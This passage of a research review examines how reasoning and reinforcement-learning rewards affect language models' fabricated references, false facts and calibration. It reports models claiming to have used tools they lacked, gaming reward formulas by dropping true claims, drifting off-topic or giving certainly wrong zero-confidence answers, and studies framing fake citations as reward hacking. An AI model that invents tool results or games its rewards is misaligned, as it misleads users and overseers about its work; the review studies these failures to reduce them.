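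The studies also differ in which errors they can detect. Mobini and colleagues would have counted the false version of "Autoformer" as verified, because its title, authors and year were right and their matching ignored the journal. If high effort led GPT-5.5 to put real papers in the wrong journals, their figures wouldn't show it. Nothing in their prompt favoured one kind of publication, so there is no particular reason to think this happened, but they did not rule it out.

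A more important difference may be how freely the models could choose. GPT-5.5 could cite any relevant work, so when it was unsure of one paper it could pick a better-known one. Mobini and colleagues acknowledge that high effort may have shifted its choices towards works that are more cited or better indexed. Two of their findings fit this idea. Nearly two-thirds of the references in each low-effort list were missing from the corresponding high-effort list, though some of that is ordinary variation between runs. The high-effort summaries also mentioned looking for landmark or foundational works more often.

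This explanation is still conjecture, because the researchers did not compare the citation counts of the two sets of references. They have published the matching database records, so someone else could make the comparison. Whether the explanation is correct matters to users. If the model recalled the same papers more accurately, it should also do better when someone needs a source for a narrow point. If it only switched to famous papers, it would produce more real references but not necessarily more useful ones. The researchers did not test whether the references were relevant.

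Niimi's rule took away much of this freedom. To follow it, a model had to pass over the conference papers it could recall best and cite journal articles, many of which it could probably recall less well. Reasoning made both models much better at following the rule, which could explain why they also fabricated more. Without reasoning, they mostly broke the rule and cited papers they could recall.

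Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, but not the whole. Niimi found that reasoning makes models follow the rule more often, but did not run the same models without the rule. An earlier experiment by Niimi allowed conference papers and preprints, but it used GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning setting. Two other studies, one by Davis and Mahmoud and one by Zhao, Tang and Qian, connected demanding requests with false references, but neither varied the amount of reasoning.

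A direct test would run the same models on the same topics in four conditions: with and without reasoning, and with and without the journal rule. If the explanation is right, reasoning should reduce fabrications when any paper is allowed and increase them when only journal articles are. Adding an option to return fewer than ten references would show whether the models fabricate because they lack suitable articles or because the prompt requires a full list. Niimi recommends giving models an option like this in practice.

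The pressure to follow a rule can't fully explain the results, because Gemini and GPT-5.2 had the same prompt but differed in accuracy. Niimi suggests that Gemini may be more inclined to please the user, but the evidence for that comes from a much older version. The models' settings also differed, with Gemini at high and GPT-5.2 at medium.

Campbell and colleagues may have found a far larger benefit than Mobini and colleagues partly because they switched reasoning on, whereas Mobini and colleagues raised it from low to high effort. A model at low effort already reasons a little, so if the first bit of reasoning helps most, as it did for GPT-5.2 in the legal conversations, comparing low with high effort misses much of the gain. Nobody has reported how GPT-5.5 does on the same 1,000 papers with reasoning off, so this explanation too is conjecture for references. It also can't explain Niimi's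 results, which come from switching reasoning on, or nearly so. GPT-5.5 also had less room to improve, because only 12.4% of its references were unresolved at low effort, whereas Campbell and colleagues' model fabricated 39% with reasoning off.

If stored knowledge limits how much reasoning can help, that would also explain the small gains beyond low effort. At high effort, GPT-5.5 still gave more than one unresolved reference in a typical list of 20. These studies can't show whether more reasoning would eliminate the remaining unresolved references, because none of them measured which papers the models had stored.

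## Training experiments that reward reasoning, facts or real references

Unlike a reasoning setting, training changes a model's weights, so it can also change how well the model uses its reasoning. Developers train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. Researchers have tried rewarding sound reasoning, true statements and real references, but they rarely checked whether rewarding one of these improved the others.

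### How outcome and process rewards work

An outcome reward is given for the final answer, and a process reward is given for each step. To show the difference, the two solutions below answer a question from the library letter: does a Sunday visit or a weekday visit cost the town less? Both reach the right answer. The numbers in brackets are invented and represent a scorer's estimates of the probability that each step is correct.

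| | Solution A | Solution B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | Sunday: £40,000 ÷ 8,000 = £5 (0.98) | Sunday: £40,000 ÷ 8,000 = £50 (0.03) |
| Step 2 | Weekday: £200,000 ÷ 50,000 = £4 (0.97) | Weekday: £200,000 ÷ 50,000 = £4 (0.97) |
| Step 3 | A weekday visit costs less (0.96) | A weekday visit costs less (0.96) |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 |
| Process score | 0.91 | 0.03 |

The solutions get the same outcome reward, although B's first division is wrong and its final answer is right by luck. The process score is the product of the three probabilities, so one bad step is enough to bring it close to zero.

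This way of scoring comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to maths problems, and the researchers trained another version to predict the labels. For each of 500 test problems, they generated 1,860 solutions and kept the one with the highest process score, which was right 78.2% of the time. On 234 newer exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, the process scorer picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer. Those two scorers were trained on different data, but process scoring also did better when the researchers trained smaller scorers on identical solutions.

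Lightman and colleagues used the scorer only to choose among finished solutions. Reinforcement learning also uses the scores to train the model that writes the solutions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a common method, in which the model writes a group of answers to a question and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, outcome rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Training then makes every token in the right answer more likely, including those of any false sentence in it. If all four answers are wrong, the adjusted rewards are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A process reward can penalise a bad step even when the final result is right.

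In principle, process rewards may have less of an advantage than these examples suggest. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover enough cases, learning from outcome rewards needs at most polynomially more examples than learning from process rewards. But neither kind of reward can correct an error that its scorer doesn't detect.

### Scoring a step that cites an invented paper

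Suppose solution A continues with a fourth step: "Harlow and Pettit (2014) found that Sunday hours attract people who never come on weekdays." The article doesn't exist, but the sentence fits the topic and doesn't contradict the earlier steps. A scorer that is given only the text might give it 0.90, which leaves the solution with 0.82. A sentence about Tebb's real but obscure article might also get 0.90, in which case the score wouldn't favor citing the real article over the invented one.

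The labelling rules that Lightman and colleagues used don't ensure that invented citations are caught. Labellers accepted a step if it was reasonable, correct and contained only calculations that are easy to verify. An invented citation fails this test, but a labeller must look it up to find out, and maths solutions seldom require that. The scorer is a language model, so without a lookup it can detect a false reference only if its weights contain enough information about real ones.

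A stricter scorer might give 0.50 to every reference it doesn't recognise. Both versions would then score 0.46, while solution A without any reference would still score 0.91. Training on those scores would teach the model to leave out obscure references, including real ones. Looking up each reference avoids this. If the scorer gives 0.99 to an article it finds and 0.01 to one it doesn't, the two versions score 0.90 and 0.01.

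Lightman and colleagues mention models' tendency to invent facts as a reason for their work. But they tested only maths and science problems, and they say it is unknown how far the results extend beyond maths.

### What training for reasoning did to facts

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared twelve models in six pairs. One model in each pair had been trained to reason, either through large-scale reinforcement learning or through distillation, which here means learning from reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; HaluEval, in which the model picks the correct one of two answers; and HalluQA, which is in Chinese. The reasoning models made more errors on all three. The table shows the share of truthful or correct answers for three of the pairs and for two OpenAI models that Li and Ng tested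 separately.

| Without and with reasoning training | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0%, 45.2% | 70.6%, 51.8% | 59.1%, 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version | 26.4%, 8.8% | 36.7%, 14.6% | 12.2%, 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B and its distilled version | 36.7%, 6.9% | 38.4%, 11.6% | 32.0%, 3.1% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 59.0%, 62.4% | 62.6%, 70.2% | 53.1%, 56.0% |

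The OpenAI models are an exception to the pattern, since o1 reasons at length and did better than GPT-4o on every test. This shows that a reasoning model need not be worse on facts, but OpenAI may have trained o1 on facts as well as reasoning, so the improvement may not have come from reasoning.

The very low scores of the distilled models are hard to interpret. Random guessing on HaluEval would be right about half the time, and a model that had only forgotten facts should do no worse. A score of 11.6% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer in the format the prompt required. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 is more convincing, though R1's 51.8% on HaluEval is close to chance.

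Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from a mistake in the reasoning. In other cases the reasoning was correct but the final answer didn't match it, or R1 reached the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. Li and Ng's categories don't separate false facts from bad inferences, so some of what they call reasoning errors may come from missing or misapplied knowledge.

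They suspect outcome rewards are to blame, partly because these rewards can leave a model stuck. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, its reward is always zero, which provides no signal for how to change it. An outcome reward of 1 or 0 also gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong guess.

A similar decline appears in longer answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) used six tests that ask for detailed answers, such as biographies, and checked each claim against Google results. On average, the results supported 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's claims and 44.7% of R1's. They supported 51.4% of claims from Qwen2.5 32B and 38.3% from QwQ, a reasoning model from the same developer. QwQ gave more supported claims per answer than Qwen2.5 32B (27.3 versus 21.9), but the number of unsupported claims rose by more.

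References may not get worse in the same way. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 fabricated fewer references than the later DeepSeek-V3.1. Tests of general facts are therefore a poor substitute for counting fabricated references.

### Reasoning and invented tools

Some models can call tools, which are functions such as a weather lookup. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models invent tools they don't have. They wrote requests that need one of 296 tools, then gave the model either no tool or an irrelevant one. When a user asked for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant through a tool that wasn't available, Qwen2.5 7B claimed to have used the tool and gave the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

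Inventing a tool resembles fabricating a reference, because the model presents the result of a lookup that never happened. But the prompt shows which tools are available, so the model has enough information to decline. A lack of stored knowledge therefore can't explain a rise in invented tools. The rise suggests instead that the model answers more readily.

To test whether reasoning training causes such a change, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B in several ways. The first two rows below show results from reinforcement learning on tasks that need tools, with the same data and reward.

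| Qwen2.5 7B | Invented results with no tool | Invented or misused tools with an irrelevant one | Reward on tool tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After training without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After training with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |

Reasoning may not fully explain this large gap. The model that reasoned also learned the tool tasks much better, so it may just have become more likely to use tools. In an experiment that partly answers this objection, Yin and colleagues trained the same model only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with no tools. Its rate of invented tool use still rose as its maths improved. The published paper's abstract calls the relationship causal, which is fair for the effect of this training on this model, but doesn't show that better reasoning always has the same effect.

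The effect was much smaller in larger models. When no tool was available, DeepSeek-V3 invented a tool in 10.8% of cases and R1 did so in 17.6%. The rate was 1.0% for the ordinary version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 4.4% for its reasoning version. Qwen3 8B's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% with reasoning switched on (from 12 to 16 of 296 requests), which could be chance. Still, Yin and colleagues report no comparison in which the rate fell.

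Telling the trained model not to use tools it hadn't received barely reduced how often it did so, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it on pairs of good and bad responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered its reward on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. The experiments didn't include process rewards.

### Rewards for true statements

If outcome rewards ignore false statements in the reasoning, an obvious remedy is to check those statements. Li and Ng did this with the reward

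R = a + (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)/N

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and N is the number of sentences in the reasoning. Each f is 1 if supplied Wikipedia passages support the sentence, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither. A right answer with three supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted would get 1 + 2/5 = 1.4. The method also makes the tokens of a contradicted sentence less likely when the answer as a whole did well.

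Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 factual questions with this reward and about 8,000 maths problems with an ordinary outcome reward. Compared with the base model, the share of correct answers rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. The maths training probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500. But when Li and Ng repeated the training on the same questions with only the outcome reward, the model did worse on both MATH-500 and HaluEval than it had with the reward for facts. This suggests that rewarding facts can also help with reasoning, although too many factual questions seemed to hurt, since maths scores fell when Li and Ng used 8,000.

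The reward would probably not penalize a fabricated reference. Wikipedia passages about the question would rarely mention an invented article, whether to support or contradict it, so a sentence citing one would score 0, the same as harmless filler such as "Wait".

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a stricter check in *KnowRL*. Another model split the reasoning into single facts, and the reward included the share that a knowledge base supported, so each unsupported fact lowered the reward. The model being trained also gained 2 points for a correct final answer or 1 for declining to answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer, and gained or lost 1 for its format.

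One experiment tested a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on 300 SimpleQA questions before and after training. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model gave five correct answers each time, so the training replaced about 60 wrong answers with refusals and did not improve recall.

The points for final answers explain why. A model with probability p of being right expects 2p − (1 − p) points from answering and 1 point from declining, so answering has the higher expected score only if p is above two-thirds. Ren and colleagues then changed the score for declining to −1, so any guess with some chance of being right scored higher on average than declining. At first the model still declined more often, but it later learned to guess, and wrong answers ended up at 78.7%.

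Their other comparisons show that the fact check did little to reduce wrong answers on SimpleQA. Wrong answers were already down to 60.7% with rewards for format and final answers but no fact check. They rose to 80.7% with rewards for format and facts but not final answers, compared with 74.0% for format alone. This second version did best on reasoning, with 47.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 39.4% for format alone, and 40% on a maths contest, compared with 30%. The contest has only 30 problems, so that gap is three problems, and these figures come from single runs. If the GPQA result holds up, checking facts during training improved scientific reasoning without changing recall of obscure facts.

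Long answers offer more ways to game a reward. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number with support. B is 1 if another model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weight of the last two terms.

The first term alone can reward a model for leaving out supported claims. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 30/41, or 0.73. Dropping the 10 unsupported claims and 20 of the supported ones raises the score to 10/11, or 0.91. The second term rewards detail, but a model can score well on both terms by changing the subject. When Chen and colleagues asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The third term is meant to prevent this.

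| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Judge preferred the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Truth | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Truth and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Truth and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version with the best factual scores did worst with the judge because it padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. The version with the relevance term is more impressive because it roughly halved the unsupported claims, from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, while giving more supported ones. Unlike the model that Ren and colleagues trained, it didn't improve by saying less. About half of the improvement came from an earlier stage of training on the model's own most accurate answers, and the rest from reinforcement learning.

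The gain in true claims without search doesn't contradict the information bound, because the model may have learned to mention facts it could recall well, much as GPT-5.5 may have chosen better-known papers. But Chen and colleagues didn't ask the model for references.

### Better recall without written reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also improve recall when the model does no visible reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with seven or eight billion weights to answer factual questions directly, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't learn the test answers during training.

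On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen. Across all three models and four tests, the average relative gain was about 27%. Asking the untrained models to reason step by step helped less than training did, and less consistently.

The training seems to have made stored answers more probable rather than adding new ones. After training, the models got about as many questions right in one or two attempts as they previously had in 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the difference between the trained and untrained models nearly disappeared, because the untrained models usually produced the right answer at some point too.

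Before training, Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each test question. They looked at the questions a model had gotten wrong when it gave its single most likely answer. Training corrected about 84% of these errors when the right answer had appeared at least 65 times among the 128 samples, about 52% when it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6% to 13% when it had never appeared.

The training questions that helped most were those the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. Training on these alone gave about 83% of the full gain. Over many repetitions, the model sometimes produced a right answer, and the reward then made that answer more likely.

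On SimpleQA, accuracy stayed around 4% to 5%. The models rarely answered these questions correctly, so there were few right answers to reward. The same would probably be true of page numbers in references, but Yang and colleagues didn't test references. They report only accuracy, so it's unclear whether the trained models also became less willing to decline to answer.

### A reward for references that exist

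Rushank Goyal, a Stanford student, rewarded real references directly in a 2026 course project. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The model couldn't search. A program looked up each reference in Crossref and OpenAlex and computed

R = (V − 2I)/N − 0.1 × k/S

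where V is the number of references it could match, I is the number it couldn't, and N is the total. S is the number of sentences in the answer and k is the number without a citation. An answer with no references gets −1.

One test question asked about the symptoms and treatment of irritable bowel syndrome. The untrained model's best answer had eight references, two of them real. If every sentence carries a citation, the reward's last term is zero and the reward is (2 − 12)/8 = −1.25. After training, the best answer had nine references, five of them real, for a reward of (5 − 8)/9 = −0.33. It now began with a real review from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

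Over the whole test, the share of references the program couldn't match fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The 160 answers contained 287 real references, up from 168, but the number of false ones fell only slightly, from about 990 to 945. Each answer still had roughly six false references on average. Rewards rose on 30 of the 40 questions.

Some of the improvement may come from how the program checks references. If a reference included a DOI that led to a different paper, the program rejected it, even if the title belonged to a real article. During training, the share of references with a DOI dropped from 54% to 14%. The program may therefore have accepted some references because the model left out a wrong DOI, not because it recalled a better paper. Leaving out wrong DOIs would still help readers, but it would reduce distorted references rather than fabricated ones.

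The program's formula also passes a reference with an exact title and the right year even if every author is wrong. Goyal didn't count such errors, so the training could have increased them without anyone noticing.

Another weakness of the reward is that, ignoring the small term for uncited sentences, an answer with references scores higher than one without only if more than a third of the references are real. Even after training, fewer than a quarter were, so the model would have scored higher by citing none. Instead, it gave slightly more references per answer (7.7, up from 7.2). It may never have produced an answer without references during training, in which case it couldn't have learned that such answers score higher.

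The trained model also cited famous papers more often, sometimes when they didn't fit the question. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known papers about cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward checks only that a paper exists, so an irrelevant paper scores as well as a relevant one.

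Goyal ran the training once for each setting and chose the best saved version by its score on the same 40 test questions, which probably makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is. Further training made the model slightly worse, and 79.7% of its references were false at the end. A Llama model with 70 billion weights did better than both versions without this training, with 68.5% false references. Larger models also did better in the test by Topaz and colleagues.

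Better-funded projects, including *ATTRICITE* (2026), *DR Tulu* (2025) and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), have also rewarded citations. But their models cite documents they have retrieved, which is a different task from recalling a reference.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a larger study of training without search, Naboulsi (2026) asked 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The study covered 12 open models or saved versions of them, from base models to versions that had been through several stages of later training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with that training. The change in fabrication when citations were requested was also 47.8 percentage points higher in the trained versions than in the base models.

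One explanation is that developers reward answers that look well sourced without checking the sources. Naboulsi found that a scorer trained only on surface features of citations rated the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But the trained models may simply follow instructions better, including instructions to cite something they can't recall. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. The study didn't vary the training reward, so it can't show whether the reward was the cause.

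### Which rewards changed which errors

The rewards mostly improved what they measured, with some effects on other errors. The table gives the results for models without search.

| Reward | Reasoning | Facts | References |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct steps in maths | Better choice among solutions | Not reported | Not reported |
| Correct final answers in maths or tool tasks | Better | Worse in several model pairs, and more invented tools | Not reported |
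| Reasoning that matches Wikipedia | Better, partly from maths training | Better | Not reported |
| Supported facts, right answers and refusals | Mixed | Fewer wrong answers but no more right ones on SimpleQA | Not reported |
| True and relevant long answers | Not reported | Better, with more true claims | Not reported |
| Correct answers without written reasoning | Not reported | Better on three of four tests | Not reported |
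| References that exist | Not reported | Not reported | Somewhat better |

None of these experiments counted a model's fabricated references before and after training it to reason, so the table lacks the comparison that matters most for transfer. The rise in invented tools suggests that such training could make fabrication worse, while the gains from checking facts suggest that some kinds could help.

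The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Li and Ng have published their code, as have Yin and colleagues, and a program can check whether a reference exists. Someone could repeat the training, save the model at several points and give each version the same requests for references. The program would need to check authors and journals as well as titles to catch distorted references too.

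## Training models to state uncertainty or decline

A model that can't recall a reference can still leave it out. Whether it does depends partly on how developers score "I don't know". When Ren and colleagues changed only that score, a model that had learned to decline learned to guess instead. Other researchers have based abstention and calibration training methods on this idea.

### Why the usual grading favours guessing

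Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses.

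Their remedy is to make wrong answers cost something and to state the cost in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering is worth on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure of a reference can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from giving it and 0 from declining, so it should decline. At t = 0.5 the penalty is only 1 point and the same reference is worth 0.2, so it should answer.

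Because the question includes the confidence threshold t, one model could serve users with different needs. Someone looking for reading suggestions might set t at 0.3, while a lawyer might choose 0.99. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring added to the main tests on which developers already compete. They argue that a separate hallucination test would change little if models still lost points for declining on all the others.

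### Calibration without knowledge

Threshold scoring works only if the model is roughly calibrated, but a model can be calibrated without being accurate. A model that gets every reference wrong is perfectly calibrated if it gives each one 0% confidence.

Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence can separate real references from fabricated ones. Suppose 12 of a model's 100 references are real, and it gives each one a confidence of 12%. The model is calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to pick out the 12. Researchers therefore report two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers with similar confidence. AUROC is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

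### The Brier reward

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting and is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted it from an ordinary outcome reward:

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states.

| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.1 |
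| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.01 |

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by stating a confidence of p, and that reward is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also gets more reward by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

The first term is necessary because, without it, a model can get the highest possible reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it did this and reached perfect calibration with zero accuracy.

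Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that combining the two terms is safe only if the Brier term has a weight of at most 1. With a weight of 2, the average reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model would then earn more reward by writing nonsense with a confidence of 0 than by offering its best guess. Obscure references mostly fall in that range, so a badly weighted reward could be especially harmful for them.

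The Brier reward and threshold scoring are closely related. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rescales the threshold rule so that, with a confidence threshold of t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 2t − 1. If a model declines whenever its stated confidence is below t, its average score over all values of t from 0 to 1 is exactly the Brier reward.

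### From maths and documents to obscure facts

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B separately on HotpotQA and on 15,000 maths problems. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two supplied paragraphs, but the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence. For each dataset, they trained one copy of the model with the Brier reward and another with the ordinary reward, which is given only for right answers. The table compares the two copies, with the ordinary reward first.

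| Trained on | Tested on | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 37, 3 points | 50%, 69% |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 38, 6 points | 50%, 73% |
| HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 88, 34 points | 50%, 60% |
| Maths | Maths | 26, 10 points | 47%, 67% |
| Maths | TriviaQA | 43, 10 points | 50%, 67% |
| Maths | SimpleQA | 84, 54 points | 53%, 52% |

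Calibration learned on maths carried over well to TriviaQA, which is strong evidence that something general transfers from reasoning tasks to factual ones. The calibration carried over much less well to the obscure facts in SimpleQA, where the model's confidence fell overall but still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy hardly changed in most of these tests, though the maths-trained model's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 15.2% to 12.0%.

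One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained with the ordinary reward answered Laurence C. Smith and stated 100% confidence. The model trained with the Brier reward answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek", added that this was not a well-known figure in oceanography, and stated 25% confidence. Training with the Brier reward lowered the stated confidence but didn't stop the model from giving a false name.

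The model with the Brier reward also wrote an analysis of its own doubts before it stated its confidence. The analysis reduced calibration error, but the reward reduced it more. Across six tests that the HotpotQA model hadn't trained on, prompting the ordinary model to write such an analysis cut calibration error from 46 points to 39. The Brier reward cut it to 26 without the analysis and 21 with it.

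Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models to decline to answer rather than state a numerical confidence. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1, so answering scored better on average than declining only when the chance of being right was above 50%. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions need several facts. The results below are averages over these three test sets for Llama 3.1 8B without documents.

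| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 29.5% | 55.9% | 14.6% |
| After training with 1, 0 and −1 | 28.4% | 21.9% | 49.7% |
| After training with 1 for right and −1 for anything else | 34.7% | 65.3% | 0% |

The model lost one right answer per 100 questions and avoided 34 wrong ones. This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the same training without credit for declining raised the number of right answers to nearly 35. Compared with that version, the model lost six right answers and avoided 43 wrong ones, which is still a good tradeoff for most purposes. The model had evidently learned to recognize many of the questions it would get wrong, including questions from sets it had never trained on.

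Wei and colleagues also tested for an effect in the opposite direction, from facts to reasoning. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, while the model declined only 2.7% of the time. The improvement is close to real transfer, but small.

Training a model to follow whatever threshold the user states has proved harder. When Wu and colleagues tried it on maths problems, the model declined equally often at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the step in the usual training method that divides rewards by their standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1 at a threshold of 50%, and 1, −9, −9 and −9 at 90%. After the division, both sets become 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so the larger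 penalty has no extra effect on what the model learns.

He and colleagues left out the division and reduced the largest penalties as training went on. They trained two Qwen3 models on an equal mix of maths and HotpotQA. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from 68% to 81%.

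That average hides the same weakness that Damani and colleagues found. On three sets of maths problems, the larger model's accuracy fell short of the stated thresholds by an average of 0.3 points or less. On SimpleQA it fell short by 36.8 points, almost as much as a model with ordinary training (37.2). This implies that only about 9% of the answers it chose to give were right, compared with 8.3% when it had to answer every question. It declined far more often than the ordinary model, but its choice of which questions to decline was little better than random. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such tests mostly reflect missing knowledge, so the model's confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

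Wu and colleagues trained a model with only four billion parameters on maths alone, and its calibration error on SimpleQA was comparable to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its factual accuracy was much lower than theirs, and a model that is nearly always wrong can be well calibrated just by expressing little confidence in anything.

None of these four studies asked a model for a reference. If references behave like trivia, a model calibrated on maths should become appropriately doubtful about moderately well-known papers. For obscure papers, it would probably express less confidence in both real and invented ones. Damani and colleagues have published their models, so testing this would mostly require asking the models for references and looking them up.

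### What models can tell about their own references

References may be easier to judge than SimpleQA answers because a model can be asked more questions about them. Agrawal and colleagues asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each title. The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for a small Llama 2 model. The researchers then asked each model two kinds of question about the titles it had produced, without letting it search.

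For the direct question, the researchers asked the model ten times whether the paper exists and took the share of "yes" answers as the model's confidence. For the indirect question, they asked three times, in separate conversations, who wrote the paper and measured how closely the lists of authors agreed. The idea comes from police interviews, in which witnesses who invented a story together may all answer "yes" to a leading question but give different details.

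For GPT-4, the best direct question scored a real title above an invented one 88.7% of the time, and the indirect question did so 87.8% of the time. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model. The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, but neither kind worked well for the two smaller Llama models or GPT-3.

Some invented references passed the check because they resembled famous works. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, all three times it was asked who wrote it, gave the names of a real textbook's authors. That textbook is called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Real papers failed when the model could produce their titles but not their authors. The method needs many extra queries per reference, and Agrawal and colleagues themselves call it impractically expensive.

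Consistency is also a useful signal in newer models. In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues scored how consistently references recurred across runs. The average score reached 0.58 for real references but no more than 0.23 for invented ones. Their direct questions worked far worse than Agrawal's did with GPT-4, perhaps because GPT-4 was judging titles it had generated.

A single statement of confidence is much less reliable than repeated questions, at least without special training. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely available models which article of a data protection law covers a given matter. The models could reply that no such article exists or that they were unsure. On direct questions, they were right at least 94% of the time about the EU's law, which is widely discussed online, and 7% to 40% of the time about Saudi Arabia's. The 90 wrong citations had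 an average stated confidence of 91%, so almost any confidence threshold would have let most of them through. The sample is small, and a wrong article number in a real law is closer to a distorted reference than to an invented one.

Alrajeh's trick questions show that declining correctly can take knowledge, since a model has to know a law fairly well to say that it doesn't contain a particular article. The questions were about articles that don't exist, and the models correctly declined 89% of those about the EU law but only 50% of those about the Saudi one.

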